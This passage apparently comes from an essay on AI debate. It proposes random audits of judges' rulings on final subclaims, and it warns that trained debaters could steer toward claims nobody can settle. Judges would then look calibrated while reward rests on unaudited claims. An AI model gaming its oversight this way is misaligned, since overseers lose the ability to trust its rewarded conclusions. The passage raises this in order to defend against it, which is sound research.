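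Auditing real debates would avoid relying on test questions that differ from real ones. After a judge has ruled, a team could pick some of the final subclaims at random and spend days or weeks trying to settle them. The choice should be random because a team that checked only the rulings it doubted would miss errors in the rest, just as a doctor who X-rays only the patients she suspects are ill misses illness in the others. Auditing about 100 subclaims on which a panel was 90% confident would be enough to tell whether it is calibrated or right only 75% of the time, provided the subclaims do not all depend on the same fact.

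But an audit covers only the subclaims that someone can eventually settle, and researchers could not score 44% of the forecasts in the later Canadian study of intelligence analysts. If debaters learn to end on subclaims that nobody can settle, judges may look well calibrated on the audited subclaims while most of the reward depends on the others. Auditors should also publish the share of subclaims they could not settle, and treat a rise in that share as a warning even if calibration looks good.
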